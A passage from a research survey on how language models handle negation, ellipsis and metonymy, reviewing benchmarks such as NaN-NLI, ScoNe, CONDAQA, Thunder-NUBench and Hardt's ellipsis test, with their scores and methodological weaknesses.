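The study did not run this test on its newest models, but they showed the opposite pattern on a related one. The task was to choose the word that fits what the listener already knows, such as "the" instead of "a" before "sun". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly when completing a sentence, but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate when judging whether a finished sentence was appropriate. A model's skill at either completing or judging sentences is therefore a poor guide to its skill at the other, and researchers who use a model as a grader need to check it on the specific task it will grade. Sathyanathan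 and colleagues checked theirs against 397 responses that people had also labelled, and it had an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

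## Negation in prompted models, 2022 onwards

Most presuppositions survive a "not", but other parts of the sentence's meaning change, and a reader has to work out which. That takes four steps:

1. Find the negation word, called the cue. It is often "not", but "nobody", "without" and the first syllable of "illegal" are cues too.
2. Find its scope, the words it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope includes "often", so the speaker may still call now and then.
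3. Decide whether the cue reverses the whole sentence or only part of it. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" contains a "not", but she did feel betrayed.
4. Draw the consequence. If a shop does not open on Sundays, a Sunday trip there is pointless.

In Ettinger's robin sentences, the scope of "not" is obvious. When a program mislabels one of CheckList's negated sentiment templates, the error could come from any of the four steps. From 2022, researchers wrote tests that separate the steps better.

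### Scope, nesting and consequences

Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, concentrated on the third step. Their suite, NaN-NLI, has 258 NLI pairs, with premises from a reference grammar of English. Most contain local negation, which applies to less than a whole clause:

- "They saw not one but three dolphins" means that they did see dolphins.
- "Not even Ed approved of the plan" means that Ed disapproved, while "Not only Ed approved of the plan" means that he approved.
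- "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" entails that some people have not had them.
- "Not unattractive" suggests better than average looks, so the two negatives don't simply cancel to give "attractive".

Each premise has about five hypotheses that differ from it as little as possible, often only in the position of "not". In the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a premise only if it labels all the hypotheses for that premise correctly.

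*ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) tests models on sets of six examples with up to two negations, where none, one or both affect the answer. For instance, "Ana bought a red car" entails that she bought a car, but "Ana did not buy a red car" doesn't. In "Ana, who was not in a hurry, bought a red car", the "not" does not affect the inference. In "It is not true that Ana did not buy a red car", the two negations cancel out. A model that only counts negation words will fail on some of these examples.

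RoBERTa and DeBERTa solved the ScoNe examples after fine-tuning on many similar ones. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, failed with most prompts, including those that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But it succeeded when it had to complete a short story that required the same reasoning about negation. Its failure on the NLI version was therefore at least partly due to the format.

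*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) has no premises. The model judges whether each of about 400,000 sentences about everyday knowledge is true, and two-thirds of them contain a negation. Open models did well on the affirmative sentences and poorly on the negative ones. Fine-tuning raised their scores, but they still generalised poorly. This makes the fine-tuned models' success on ScoNe seem less impressive, since they may have learned only the patterns of that dataset.

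*CONDAQA* covers the fourth step. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had online workers choose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and rewrite each one in three ways: a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, a scope edit that changes what the negation covers, and an affirmative edit that removes the negation. The workers then wrote questions about what the original passage implies and answered them for all four versions. In one passage, selling alcohol, and even carrying it outside one's home, was illegal in 2020. The scope edit keeps sales illegal but makes carrying alcohol legal, so the answer to a question about taking wine to a friend's house would change from no to yes.

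The dataset has 14,182 questions and more than 200 negation cues. The best model of 2022, a 3-billion-parameter question-answering system fine-tuned on the data, answered 73.3% of single questions correctly but got all four versions right only 42.2% of the time. People scored 91.9% and 81.6%. Part of the gap on all four versions follows from the gap on single questions, because a model with 73.3% accuracy and random errors would get all four right about 29% of the time. InstructGPT, given a few worked examples, scored 60.9% and 20.3%, and step-by-step reasoning raised these to 66.3% and 27.3%.

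The best model tended to keep its original answer after a scope edit. When it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also right on 91.0% of the edited versions whose correct answer was the same, but on only 63.2% of those whose correct answer was different.

### Model size and instruction tuning

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) used six existing benchmarks to test whether these problems diminish in larger models. One benchmark required models to complete sentences such as "Baseball isn't a type of". In the GPT-Neo family, which ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, larger models more often gave wrong completions like "sport".

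This doesn't prove that the larger models were less sensitive to "not". A small model that hasn't learned what baseball is won't produce "sport" with or without the negation, so missing knowledge can lower its error rate. Putting the true statement first, as in "Baseball is a type of sport. Baseball isn't a type of", gave better evidence. The error rate rose sharply because the models repeated the word from the first sentence.

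Instruction tuning made more difference than model size. The table gives percentage accuracy on the NLI benchmarks. The first three benchmarks are standard datasets to which other researchers had added "not", and the last column gives InstructGPT's accuracy when it was told in the prompt that the question was about negation.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-J 6B | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told about negation |
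|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with negation | 33 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MultiNLI with negation | 33 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE with negation | 50 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| NaN-NLI | 33 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| MoNLI | 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

GPT-3 scored 46.9% on NaN-NLI, barely above the 45.3% it would get by always answering "contradiction". On MoNLI, where negation creates a downward-entailing context, instruction tuning didn't help. Because a dog is a mammal, InstructGPT seems to have wrongly inferred that a man who doesn't own a dog doesn't own a mammal.

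InstructGPT's training data was not public and may have included similar questions. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on a few difficult examples. It did well, and they warned that their main findings might not apply to newer models. All the scores from 2022 and 2023 are now best treated as a record of the models of that time rather than current ones.

### Choosing the right negation

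*Thunder-NUBench* tests whether models can tell sentence negation from its near relatives. So, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and four rewritten versions, only one of which is its "standard negation", meaning that it negates the main clause. For a sentence that calls chromosome 2 the second-largest human chromosome and says that it spans more than 242 million base pairs, the options are:

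- Standard negation: it isn't the second-largest.
- Local negation: it is the second-largest but doesn't span more than 242 million base pairs.
- Contradiction: it is the smallest.
- Paraphrase: the same facts in other words.

The test has 1,261 of these items. With detailed instructions and no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 93.6% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 91.5%. Llama 3.1 8B got 51.4%, and 71% of its mistakes were local negations. Llama did worst on sentences with two main clauses. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the local negation is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", which is only one of the ways the original could be false. The full negation of "*P* and *Q*" is "not *P* or not *Q*".

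Eleven fluent English speakers averaged 78% on a sample of 50 items, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably didn't understand negation better than these people. The standard and local negations of the chromosome sentence both make the original false, and the instructions distinguish them by which verb is negated. The test therefore partly measures how carefully someone applies a technical definition. Worked examples didn't help the best models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 82.5% with ten of them.

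So and colleagues also mention several benchmarks on which scores fell significantly when the answer depended on a negation. Two of these are NoFEVER-ML and NoSNLI-ML, multilingual sets of paired examples that Vrabcová and colleagues published in 2025.

### Finding the cue and its scope

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) returned to the first two steps in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. They tested whether a model given ten solved examples from product reviews can find the cue and its scope in sentences with new combinations of words. The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to infer the task. A model that knows the scope should be able to report it in any format. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,078 sentences, with the expected output for "I do not call customer service often".

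| Task | Expected output | GPT-J 6B | Qwen 3 4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | not | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Scope, copied out | not call customer service often | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Scope, in brackets | I do not [call customer service often]. | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Scope, last word only | often | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Scope, as zeros and ones | 0 outside the scope, 1 inside | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

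Much of this variation probably has little to do with negation. The only cues in the data were "not", "no" and "n't", so a model that interpreted the task correctly should have found nearly all of them. In the last format, the sample answer has eleven digits for a seven-word sentence, so a model could hardly infer what each digit stood for. Qwen's 76% is the best evidence that it could find the scope, and its 32.6% suggests that it often missed that only the last word was wanted.

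The same study searched the models for a function vector, a pattern of internal activity that represents a task. Researchers extract it from prompts with solved examples and add it to the model's activity on a prompt without any. The vector recovered 80% to 90% of the answers that the models had got right with examples when the task was finding the cue, but between none and half when the task was finding the scope. Both models are small, and GPT-J dates from 2021, so the results may not apply to leading systems.

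### Repeating the original answer

The largest recent test uses a simpler task than any of these. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid is a correct answer to the second question, but the models often answered "Madrid".

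The questions came from six existing benchmarks: two about facts, two that require reasoning about invented people or worlds, and two about images. A program analysed the grammar of each question and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" next to the main verb. GPT-5.6 Luna then rejected 17% of the resulting pairs, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. Yoon and colleagues reserved about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final tests.

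They scored each pair in three stages. If the model got the original question right, they checked whether its answer changed under negation. If it changed, they checked whether the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as a city. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Original question right | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
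| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover four benchmarks instead of six. Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones did better, the reverse of the trend in GPT-Neo.

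In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer. The opposite would be expected if knowing the answer helped a model to exclude it. Models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often. If a model tends to say "blue" when asked what colour something isn't, it is likely to fail when the object is blue. Models changed their answers less often in such cases in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare.

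### How a model arrives at "Paris"

To find out how models produce an alternative, Yoon and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal activity on one question with the matching activity from its partner and observed how the answer changed. In Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, the process works roughly like this:

1. Information from "not" passes first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
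2. There it shifts the model's activity in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
3. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, take less from "Spain", which weakens support for "Madrid".
4. Other heads strengthen support for cities in general.
5. Certain neurons favour particular cities, such as Paris, and they tend to favour the same ones whatever the original answer was.

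The model never seems to compare its new answer with the one it has to avoid. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human reading in which people first think of Madrid and then use it to decide what to exclude.

When the model wrongly repeated "Madrid", the same process occurred but was weaker. In successful cases, negation cut the share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, the share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after negation. Artificially strengthening the changes in selected heads and neurons reduced repetition from 100% to 57.6% in a set of failed cases, so these components affect the outcome but don't fully explain it.

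The evidence is weaker on two points. Subtracting the shift had much less effect in Qwen than in the Gemma models, and it had almost no effect at one of the layers tested in Llama. The researchers also suspected that models repeat confident answers because the heads retrieve those answers more strongly, but they did not find stronger retrieval in the failed cases in any of the four models they examined.

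*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses a similar average shift to study negation in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. It has 350 generated pairs of sentences per language, with the sentences in each pair differing only in negation. A second set, based on ordinary sentences, is used to check whether the effects extend beyond the generated ones.

### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), works on logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. It exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

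target = *original* + *β*(*negated* − *original*), with *β* ≥ 1

Here *original* and *negated* are the logits for the two questions. *β* is the smallest value that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by at least the original answer's previous lead.

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for the original question, and that negation changes these to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. The target multiplies these changes by *β*, giving 10 − 2*β* for "Madrid" and 6 + *β* for "Paris". When *β* is 8/3, "Paris" scores about 8.7 and "Madrid" about 4.7, which reverses the original lead of 4. A more confident original answer requires a larger correction. The model is then trained to match the target, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

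The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the factual benchmarks and tested it on the other five. The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. Diversity is low if the model gives the same few answers to most questions of one kind.

| Training | Answer changed (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning on alternative answers | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
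| Penalising the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preferring an alternative to the original | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

The other methods changed more answers, but fine-tuning taught the model a few stock replies, and the last two often led to answers of the wrong kind. With ALiT, the average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. When the researchers split the results by whether the original answer was also the model's top-ranked answer, ALiT changed 40.2% of answers in one group and 67.1% in the other, which is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 85%. All six benchmarks also use the same four ways of negating a question. Without results on a test like ScoNe or NaN-NLI, there is no evidence that the training helps with scope or local negation.

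### What the repeated answers prove

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" except as a trick, and "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" is even stranger. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the pairs under instructions to judge grammar and ignore whether a question sounded natural. A chatbot might treat the "not" in such a question as a typing error and answer what the user probably meant. "Madrid" is still wrong if the question is taken literally, but a model could give that answer and still correctly interpret a sentence like "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays". The same doubt applied to the masked word tests, where BERT had to complete denials that people rarely write.

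Yoon and colleagues don't report whether the models could reason before answering, and they don't compare results with and without reasoning. In the mechanism they describe, the answer forms at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has the excluded answer in its context, and might make far fewer of these mistakes.

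The study has no human baseline either, although three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and of the scoring and mostly agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna. An attentive person would surely name another city, but someone answering hundreds of these questions quickly might sometimes miss the "not". The people who took *Thunder-NUBench* were far from perfect even with two hours for 50 items.

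The choice of models limits the result too. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent, but the study didn't include stronger ones such as Claude Fable 5. The improvement across the Gemma models suggests that a stronger model might do better, although GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than Gemma 3 27B.

Even so, failure rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna are too high to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, scored 91.5% on *Thunder-NUBench*, where the instructions drew attention to the negation and the correct answer was among the options shown. Recent models can evidently recognise a correct negation when that is the task, but they are less reliable when a familiar question contains a "not" and they have to supply the answer themselves.

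## Ellipsis: recovering words that were left out, 2019 onwards

Negation tests add a word that a model may overlook. In tests of ellipsis, the model has to supply words that are missing. Three constructions are common in these tests:

- In verb phrase ellipsis, a short verb such as "did" or "will" stands for a longer phrase, as in "William went running. Harold did too."
- In sluicing, only the question word of a clause remains, as in "Someone called, but I don't know who."
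- In gapping, the verb disappears from the middle of a clause, as in "The businessman is reading the report, and the customer the menu."

In each case a reader has to notice that something is missing, find the antecedent ("went running", "someone called" or "is reading") and use it to rebuild the full meaning. Most tests check only part of this process.

Verb phrase ellipsis is especially flexible. *Common Topics and Coherent Situations* (1994) treats the missing verb phrase as something like a pronoun, but does not treat gapping this way. As with a pronoun, the antecedent can be in an earlier sentence or come later, as in "Because John did, William went running." Gapping normally needs two parallel clauses side by side, so "The businessman is reading the report because the customer the menu" is ungrammatical.

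### Strict and sloppy readings

Recovering the missing meaning takes more than copying the earlier clause. In "John loves his mother, and Bill does too", copying the words gives "Bill loves his mother", which leaves open whose mother Bill loves. On the strict reading he loves John's mother, and on the sloppy reading he loves his own. Copying the meaning of the first clause, that John loves John's mother, would produce only the strict reading.

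*Ellipsis and Higher-Order Unification* (Dalrymple, Shieber and Pereira, 1991) treats the problem as an equation. Bill's role in the second clause matches John's in the first, so the missing part is a property *P* that gives the meaning of the first clause when applied to John:

*P*(John) = loves(John, mother of John)

Two solutions correspond to the two readings:

*P*(*x*) = loves(*x*, mother of John)

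*P*(*x*) = loves(*x*, mother of *x*)

Applied to Bill, the first gives the strict reading and the second the sloppy one.

Longer sentences can have more readings. *A Theory of Parallelism and the Case of VP Ellipsis* (1997) counts five for "John revised his paper before the teacher did, and Bill did too", one fewer than might be expected. In one, all three people revise their own papers. In another, Bill revises his own paper before the teacher revises John's. The ambiguity does not require a pronoun, and *Ellipsis and Quantification* applies the same distinction to other noun phrases. If John read a book he owned and Simon did too, Simon may have read the same book, another of John's books or one of his own.

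FraCaS included a few problems with strict and sloppy readings. None of the later tests below checks which reading a model has chosen.

### Finding the antecedent

Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2019), in *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, tested only whether a model could find the antecedent. They gave it a newspaper article and used the sentence with the ellipsis as the question. For "I don't know how, but it did", the answer was an earlier sentence in the article, "The whole thing worked out".

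Their best model, based on BERT, had a word-overlap F1 score of 86.01 on sluices and 78.66 on verb phrases, up from previous bests of 70.00 and 72.89. Adding coreference examples to the training data raised the verb phrase score by up to 2.9 points, which fits the comparison with pronouns. But the verb phrase test had only 78 examples, so a few answers could account for that gain.

Every question contained an ellipsis, so the model didn't have to detect one, and it didn't have to reconstruct the meaning either. In one text, a single 190-point drop "isn't likely to make much of a dent", but if there are several such drops, "it will." The antecedent is "make much of a dent", but the model chose the whole first clause, including "isn't likely to". That answer would still get an F1 score of about 60 because it contains all the right words. Even the correct phrase needs adjusting, because English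 speakers say "it will make quite a dent", not "it will make much of a dent".

Aralikatte and colleagues also followed earlier work in leaving out sluices whose annotated antecedent did not match the text word for word. Copying is least likely to be enough in those cases. Among the remaining sluices, the models had trouble when the antecedent came after the ellipsis, as in "I don't know why, but they seem to need a story."

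### Elliptical replies

People often use ellipsis to disagree. *No, they did not* (Kim, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) uses short dialogues in which one speaker says "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog" and the other replies "No, he ___ not." The best word for the gap is "did", which stands for "adopted a rescue dog". "Does" also has an antecedent, but it would deny the side remark about French cuisine.

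Kim and colleagues had six models rank six auxiliary verbs for the gap. BERT and RoBERTa almost always ranked the verb for the main clause first. But a harder test required the top two verbs to be the two with antecedents, and even the best models passed it only 20% to 30% of the time. Common verbs such as "did", "does" and "is" often ranked in the top two without having an antecedent. The smaller, compressed models ranked "did" and "does" higher whether these verbs referred to the main clause or the side remark, so they were probably relying on word frequency.

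The harder test may be too strict. "No, he has not" is also a possible reply to the claim that the nurse adopted a dog, because the omitted verb can differ in form from the verb in the claim. The results are better evidence that frequent verbs distract the models than of how often the models misunderstand a reply.

### Typical and impossible events

*We Understand Elliptical Sentences, and Language Models Should Too* (Testa, Chersoni and Lenci, 2023) arranges the 575 elliptical sentences of ELLie in groups of five. The omitted event is typical in some sentences and impossible in others. One group uses the opening "The journalist writes an article, and the professor" with the endings "a book", "a magazine" and "an apple". A reader has to supply the missing "writes" to see that the last ending is absurd.

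GPT-2 and BERT gave higher probabilities to sentences about typical events, but did not give significantly different probabilities to sentences about unusual and impossible ones. Testa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could not reconstruct the missing verb. Their other results make that conclusion less certain. GPT-2's average score was lower for the impossible ending than for the unusual one in all five parts of the dataset. The difference was significant when the researchers measured the probability of the changed words alone instead of the whole sentence.

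They also had the models fill in the missing verb directly. One prompt follows "The photographer used the camera, and the reporter did too" with "What the reporter did was ___ the camera." BERT supplied the right verb 56% of the time overall, 60% for typical events and 43% for impossible ones. It seems to have relied partly on which verbs usually go with the other words. GPT-2, which had only the words before the gap, was right at most 20% of the time.

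The scoring was strict. After "The butcher used the knife, and the soldier did too", GPT-2 wrote that what the soldier did was "to cut the meat into", which was marked wrong because the expected verb was "use". Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, and a simpler version lowered BERT's score by about 20 points on one part of the dataset. Nobody had collected human judgments of the elliptical sentences, so it is unclear how natural people would find them.

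### Hardt's paired test

In *Ellipsis-Dependent Reasoning*, Hardt (2023) designed a test that covers the whole process of recovering omitted words. A model reads "William went running. Harold did too" and answers the question "Did Harold go running?" It also answers the same question about a spelled-out version, "William went running. Harold went running too."

If the model is right about the spelled-out version and wrong about the elliptical one, ellipsis is the likely cause of the error, because the people, the activity, the order of the clauses and the question are the same in both. A model that handles "because" poorly should have trouble with both versions, so the difference between the two accuracies measures the added difficulty of ellipsis. That difference is informative only if the model does well on the spelled-out texts, since a model that always answered "no" would get the same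 score on both versions.

Hardt used six sentence structures, each with one version where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". The question for every example in the table is "Did John go running?"

| Structure | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | William went running. John did too. | William went running. But John didn't. |
| Joined clauses | William went running, and John did too. | William went running, but John didn't. |
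| Antecedent in a subordinate clause | Because William went running, John did. | Because William went running, John didn't. |
| Ellipsis in a subordinate clause | William went running after John did. | William went running after John didn't. |
| Ellipsis before the antecedent | Because John did, William went running. | Because John didn't, William went running. |
| Two activities | William didn't go running but John did. William went hiking and John didn't. | William didn't go hiking but John did. William went running and John didn't. |

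A program filled these frames from lists of 12 subjects and seven activities. For each structure, Hardt gave five GPT-3 models 500 elliptical texts and the spelled-out version of each.

The two strongest models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, were nearly perfect on both the elliptical and the spelled-out versions of the first two structures. When either the ellipsis or its antecedent was in a subordinate clause, their accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 85.8% on the elliptical texts, far below their accuracy on the spelled-out ones. They did even worse when the ellipsis came first or the text described two activities. The weaker models also had trouble with the spelled-out texts, so their results are weak evidence about ellipsis.

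When the two strongest models made errors, they almost always answered "no" where the correct answer was "yes". The lowest score for subordinate clauses is close to what a model would get by always answering "no" to a balanced set of questions. Given "William went running after John did", a model may have answered "no" by default because the sentence doesn't explicitly state that John went running. It would then also answer the "no" items correctly without resolving the ellipsis.

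Some of the sentences are awkward. Hardly anyone would say "William went running after John didn't", because "after" normally introduces something that happened. But the strongest models made almost no errors on such items, where the correct answer is "no". Their errors were on sentences like "William went running after John did", which is ordinary English. "Because William went running, John did" is less natural, since most people would add "too". Hardt did not give the test to people, so there is no human score to show how much this awkwardness matters.

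GPT-3 appears to be the last model with published results on Hardt's set. Those results date from early 2023 or earlier, so they give little indication of how current models would do. The test also covers only verb phrase ellipsis in English.

### Detecting and restoring missing words

The Hoosier Ellipsis Corpus extends the study of ellipsis to 18 languages, including Navajo and Kumaoni, an Indo-Aryan language of northern India. Each entry gives an elliptical sentence with the gap marked and a full version with the missing words restored. Some sentences have several gaps. In "Will Jimmy greet Jill first, or Jill Jimmy?", the second half lacks "will", "greet" and "first", each in a different position.

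Cavar, Mompelat and Abdo (2024), in *The Typology of Ellipsis*, introduced the corpus and used it to show how conventional parsers fail on gapping. One parser analysed "a book and Mary" as a single unit, as if John had been reading both. Cavar, Tiganj and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Ellipsis Constructions*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on three tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for English. They also trained BERT on sentences from the same corpus.

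| Task | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | GPT-4 Turbo, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sentence contains ellipsis | 94 | 59 | 64 |
| Mark where the words are missing | 70 | 18 | 26 |
| Insert the missing words | – | 22 | 34 |

A simple classifier that used cues such as the number of verbs and the presence of "too" scored 74% on the first task, more than GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo's scores probably understate its ability. The prompts defined ellipsis as gapping, sluicing and two other constructions, but left out verb phrase ellipsis. The corpus contains many examples of verb phrase ellipsis, and a model that followed the definition literally would have got them wrong. In an earlier test, GPT-4 scored 72% on the first task with a prompt that had no such list.

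The other two scores are also hard to reconcile, because GPT-4 Turbo did better at inserting the missing words than at marking gaps, even though putting words in the right place requires locating the gap. Some of its errors in marking gaps therefore probably came from the unfamiliar notation. BERT also had an advantage, because the English data included all of ELLie, whose groups each contain five nearly identical sentences. A random split would often put some of a group in the training data and the rest in the test data.

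Exact matching can make models look worse at restoring omitted words than they are, because there is often more than one acceptable way to fill a gap. "My sister lives in London and works in Amsterdam" can become "she works in Amsterdam" or "my sister works in Amsterdam". In *Two-stage Incomplete Utterance Rewriting on Editing Operation* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote lines of dialogue to make omitted words and pronouns explicit. It matched the reference exactly only 35.7% of the time, against 73.5% for a specialised model. On single-word overlap, the scores were much closer, with 85.3 for GPT-4 and 94.4 for the specialised model. The specialised model had also learned the style of the references from training examples, while GPT-4 saw only five examples.

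### Semantic parsers

The newest models with published results on an ellipsis test appear to date from 2024. In *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, Zhang and Bos (2025) fine-tuned seven models as semantic parsers, which translate a text into a formal representation of its meaning. For "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too", the representation must explicitly include that Bea likes grapes, so the parser has to rebuild the meaning as well as find the antecedent.

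The test set contains 120 texts with ellipsis from an existing corpus, with their representations corrected by hand. An F1 score measures how many parts of the correct representation the parser reproduces. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 96.3 on ordinary texts and 78.1 on the elliptical ones. Adding 600 training examples based on sentences written by GPT-4 raised its score on the elliptical texts to 89.2. Ministral 8B had the best result, 90.6.

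When Zhang and Bos read through the best model's output, they found that it had failed to copy the missing material in only three of the 120 texts. Most of the errors behind the drop involved other parts of the meaning. The model chose the wrong relation between clauses (22% of errors), attached a relation in the wrong place (20%) or put tense and negation in the wrong order (16%). More than half of the texts contain a negation in the elliptical part, as in "but she didn't". Zhang and Bos conclude that neural parsers are good at resolving ellipsis.

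That conclusion applies mainly to easy cases. In 81% of the texts, only one verb phrase could be the antecedent. The others include "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't", where the missing words could in principle be "hope to succeed" or "succeed". In most of these, choosing the nearest verb phrase gives the right answer. Zhang and Bos also had no spelled-out versions of the texts to compare. If they also ran the parsers on sentences like "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't succeed", they could measure directly how much of the drop comes from ellipsis rather than from the tense and negation around it.

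## Metonymy: one thing named for another, from place names to common nouns

In metonymy, a word stands for something associated with what it usually names. In "The guest tasted the bottle," for example, "the bottle" means the wine in it. Unlike ellipsis, metonymy doesn't require the reader to supply missing words.

Most metonymies follow regular patterns. The table shows six common ones, with examples that Pedinotti and Lenci (2020) collected for *Don't Invite BERT to Drink a Bottle*.

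| Pattern | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Container for content | The guest tasted the bottle. | wine |
| Producer for product | The author is translated into the language. | novels |
| Product for producer | The newspaper hates the politician. | editor |
| Place for people | The theater applauded the performers. | audience |
| Cause for result | The fans drowned out the announcer. | screams |
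| Possession for possessor | 76 trombones marched into the park. | musicians |

Metaphor also shifts meaning, but it connects two unrelated areas of experience. *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) contrasts "The stadium celebrated joyfully" with "The fans erupted with joy". The first sentence is metonymy because "stadium" stands for the fans, who are associated with it in the real world. The second is metaphor because it describes the fans' joy as an explosion.

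Metonymy also differs from ordinary ambiguity because it follows general patterns. A reader has to learn separately that "bank" can mean the side of a river, but someone who knows that a container can stand for its contents can apply that pattern to any container. Markert and Nissim (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 08*, point out that WordNet lists a meat sense for "chicken" but not for "rattlesnake". Readers can still easily understand "Roast rattlesnake tastes like chicken".

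### Detection and interpretation

A sentence like "The guest tasted the bottle" can be used to test detection, which means deciding whether "bottle" is a metonymy, or interpretation, which means saying what the guest tasted. Neither ability guarantees the other. A model might flag "tasted" and "bottle" as an odd combination without identifying wine as what the guest drank. A person who has never heard the word "metonymy" can understand the sentence without being able to label it.

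Most tests check only detection, which is easier to score because every example has one of two labels.

### Countries, companies and places

Metonymy, which Bentivogli and colleagues later classed as a kind of reasoning, was the subject of a 2007 competition. The organisers, Markert and Nissim, took country and company names from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and gave programs up to four sentences of context for each. "England" stands for a team in "England lost in the semi-final", and "Vietnam" stands for a war in "Sex, drugs, and Vietnam have haunted Bill Clinton's campaign". They labelled the training examples independently, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88 for countries and 0.89 for companies.

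In the simplest version of the task, programs only had to decide whether a name was literal. Since 79.4% of the country names in the test were literal, a program could get that score by always answering "literal". The five programs scored between 75.4% and 85.2%, and two of them scored below 79.4%. Those two relied mainly on nearby words, while the other three also used grammatical information, such as whether the name was the subject of the verb.

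The most detailed version of the task also asked programs to identify the metonymic pattern, which is a step towards interpretation. Only one program correctly identified any of the ten examples in which a country stood for an event, and none recognised unconventional metonymies. In *Data and models for metonymy resolution* (2009), Markert and Nissim named the scarcity of examples as the main problem.

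Identifying the right metonymic pattern doesn't fully specify the meaning. If a group of countries is ready "to provide Albania with food aid", "Albania" stands for people, but they could be the government or the whole population. Markert and Nissim note that the referent is often underspecified in this way, which makes it hard to write a single correct answer for a test of interpretation.

Later datasets supplied more examples. ReLocaR, from 2017, has 2,026 place names from Wikipedia, about half of them metonymic. WiMCor, from 2020, has 206,000 examples, which its builders extracted automatically using Wikipedia's lists of the different things a name can refer to. It also labels metonymic names with categories such as "team" or "institution". But it has only 1,029 different names, so most names in the test set also occur in the training set, as Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2020) note in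 *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution*. A model could therefore do well partly by remembering what each name usually stands for.

The datasets also differ in what they count as metonymy. According to Li and colleagues, "Moscow opposed the sanctions" is metonymic in ReLocaR but literal in the 2007 data. Markert and Nissim's own guidelines make the literal label doubtful, because they classify "America did once try to ban alcohol" as metonymic, with "America" meaning its government. They count "Britain's current account deficit" as literal because the name refers to a political entity. The distinction between a country's government and the country as a political entity is fine, and a model could draw it slightly differently without misunderstanding either example.

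### Comparing word vectors

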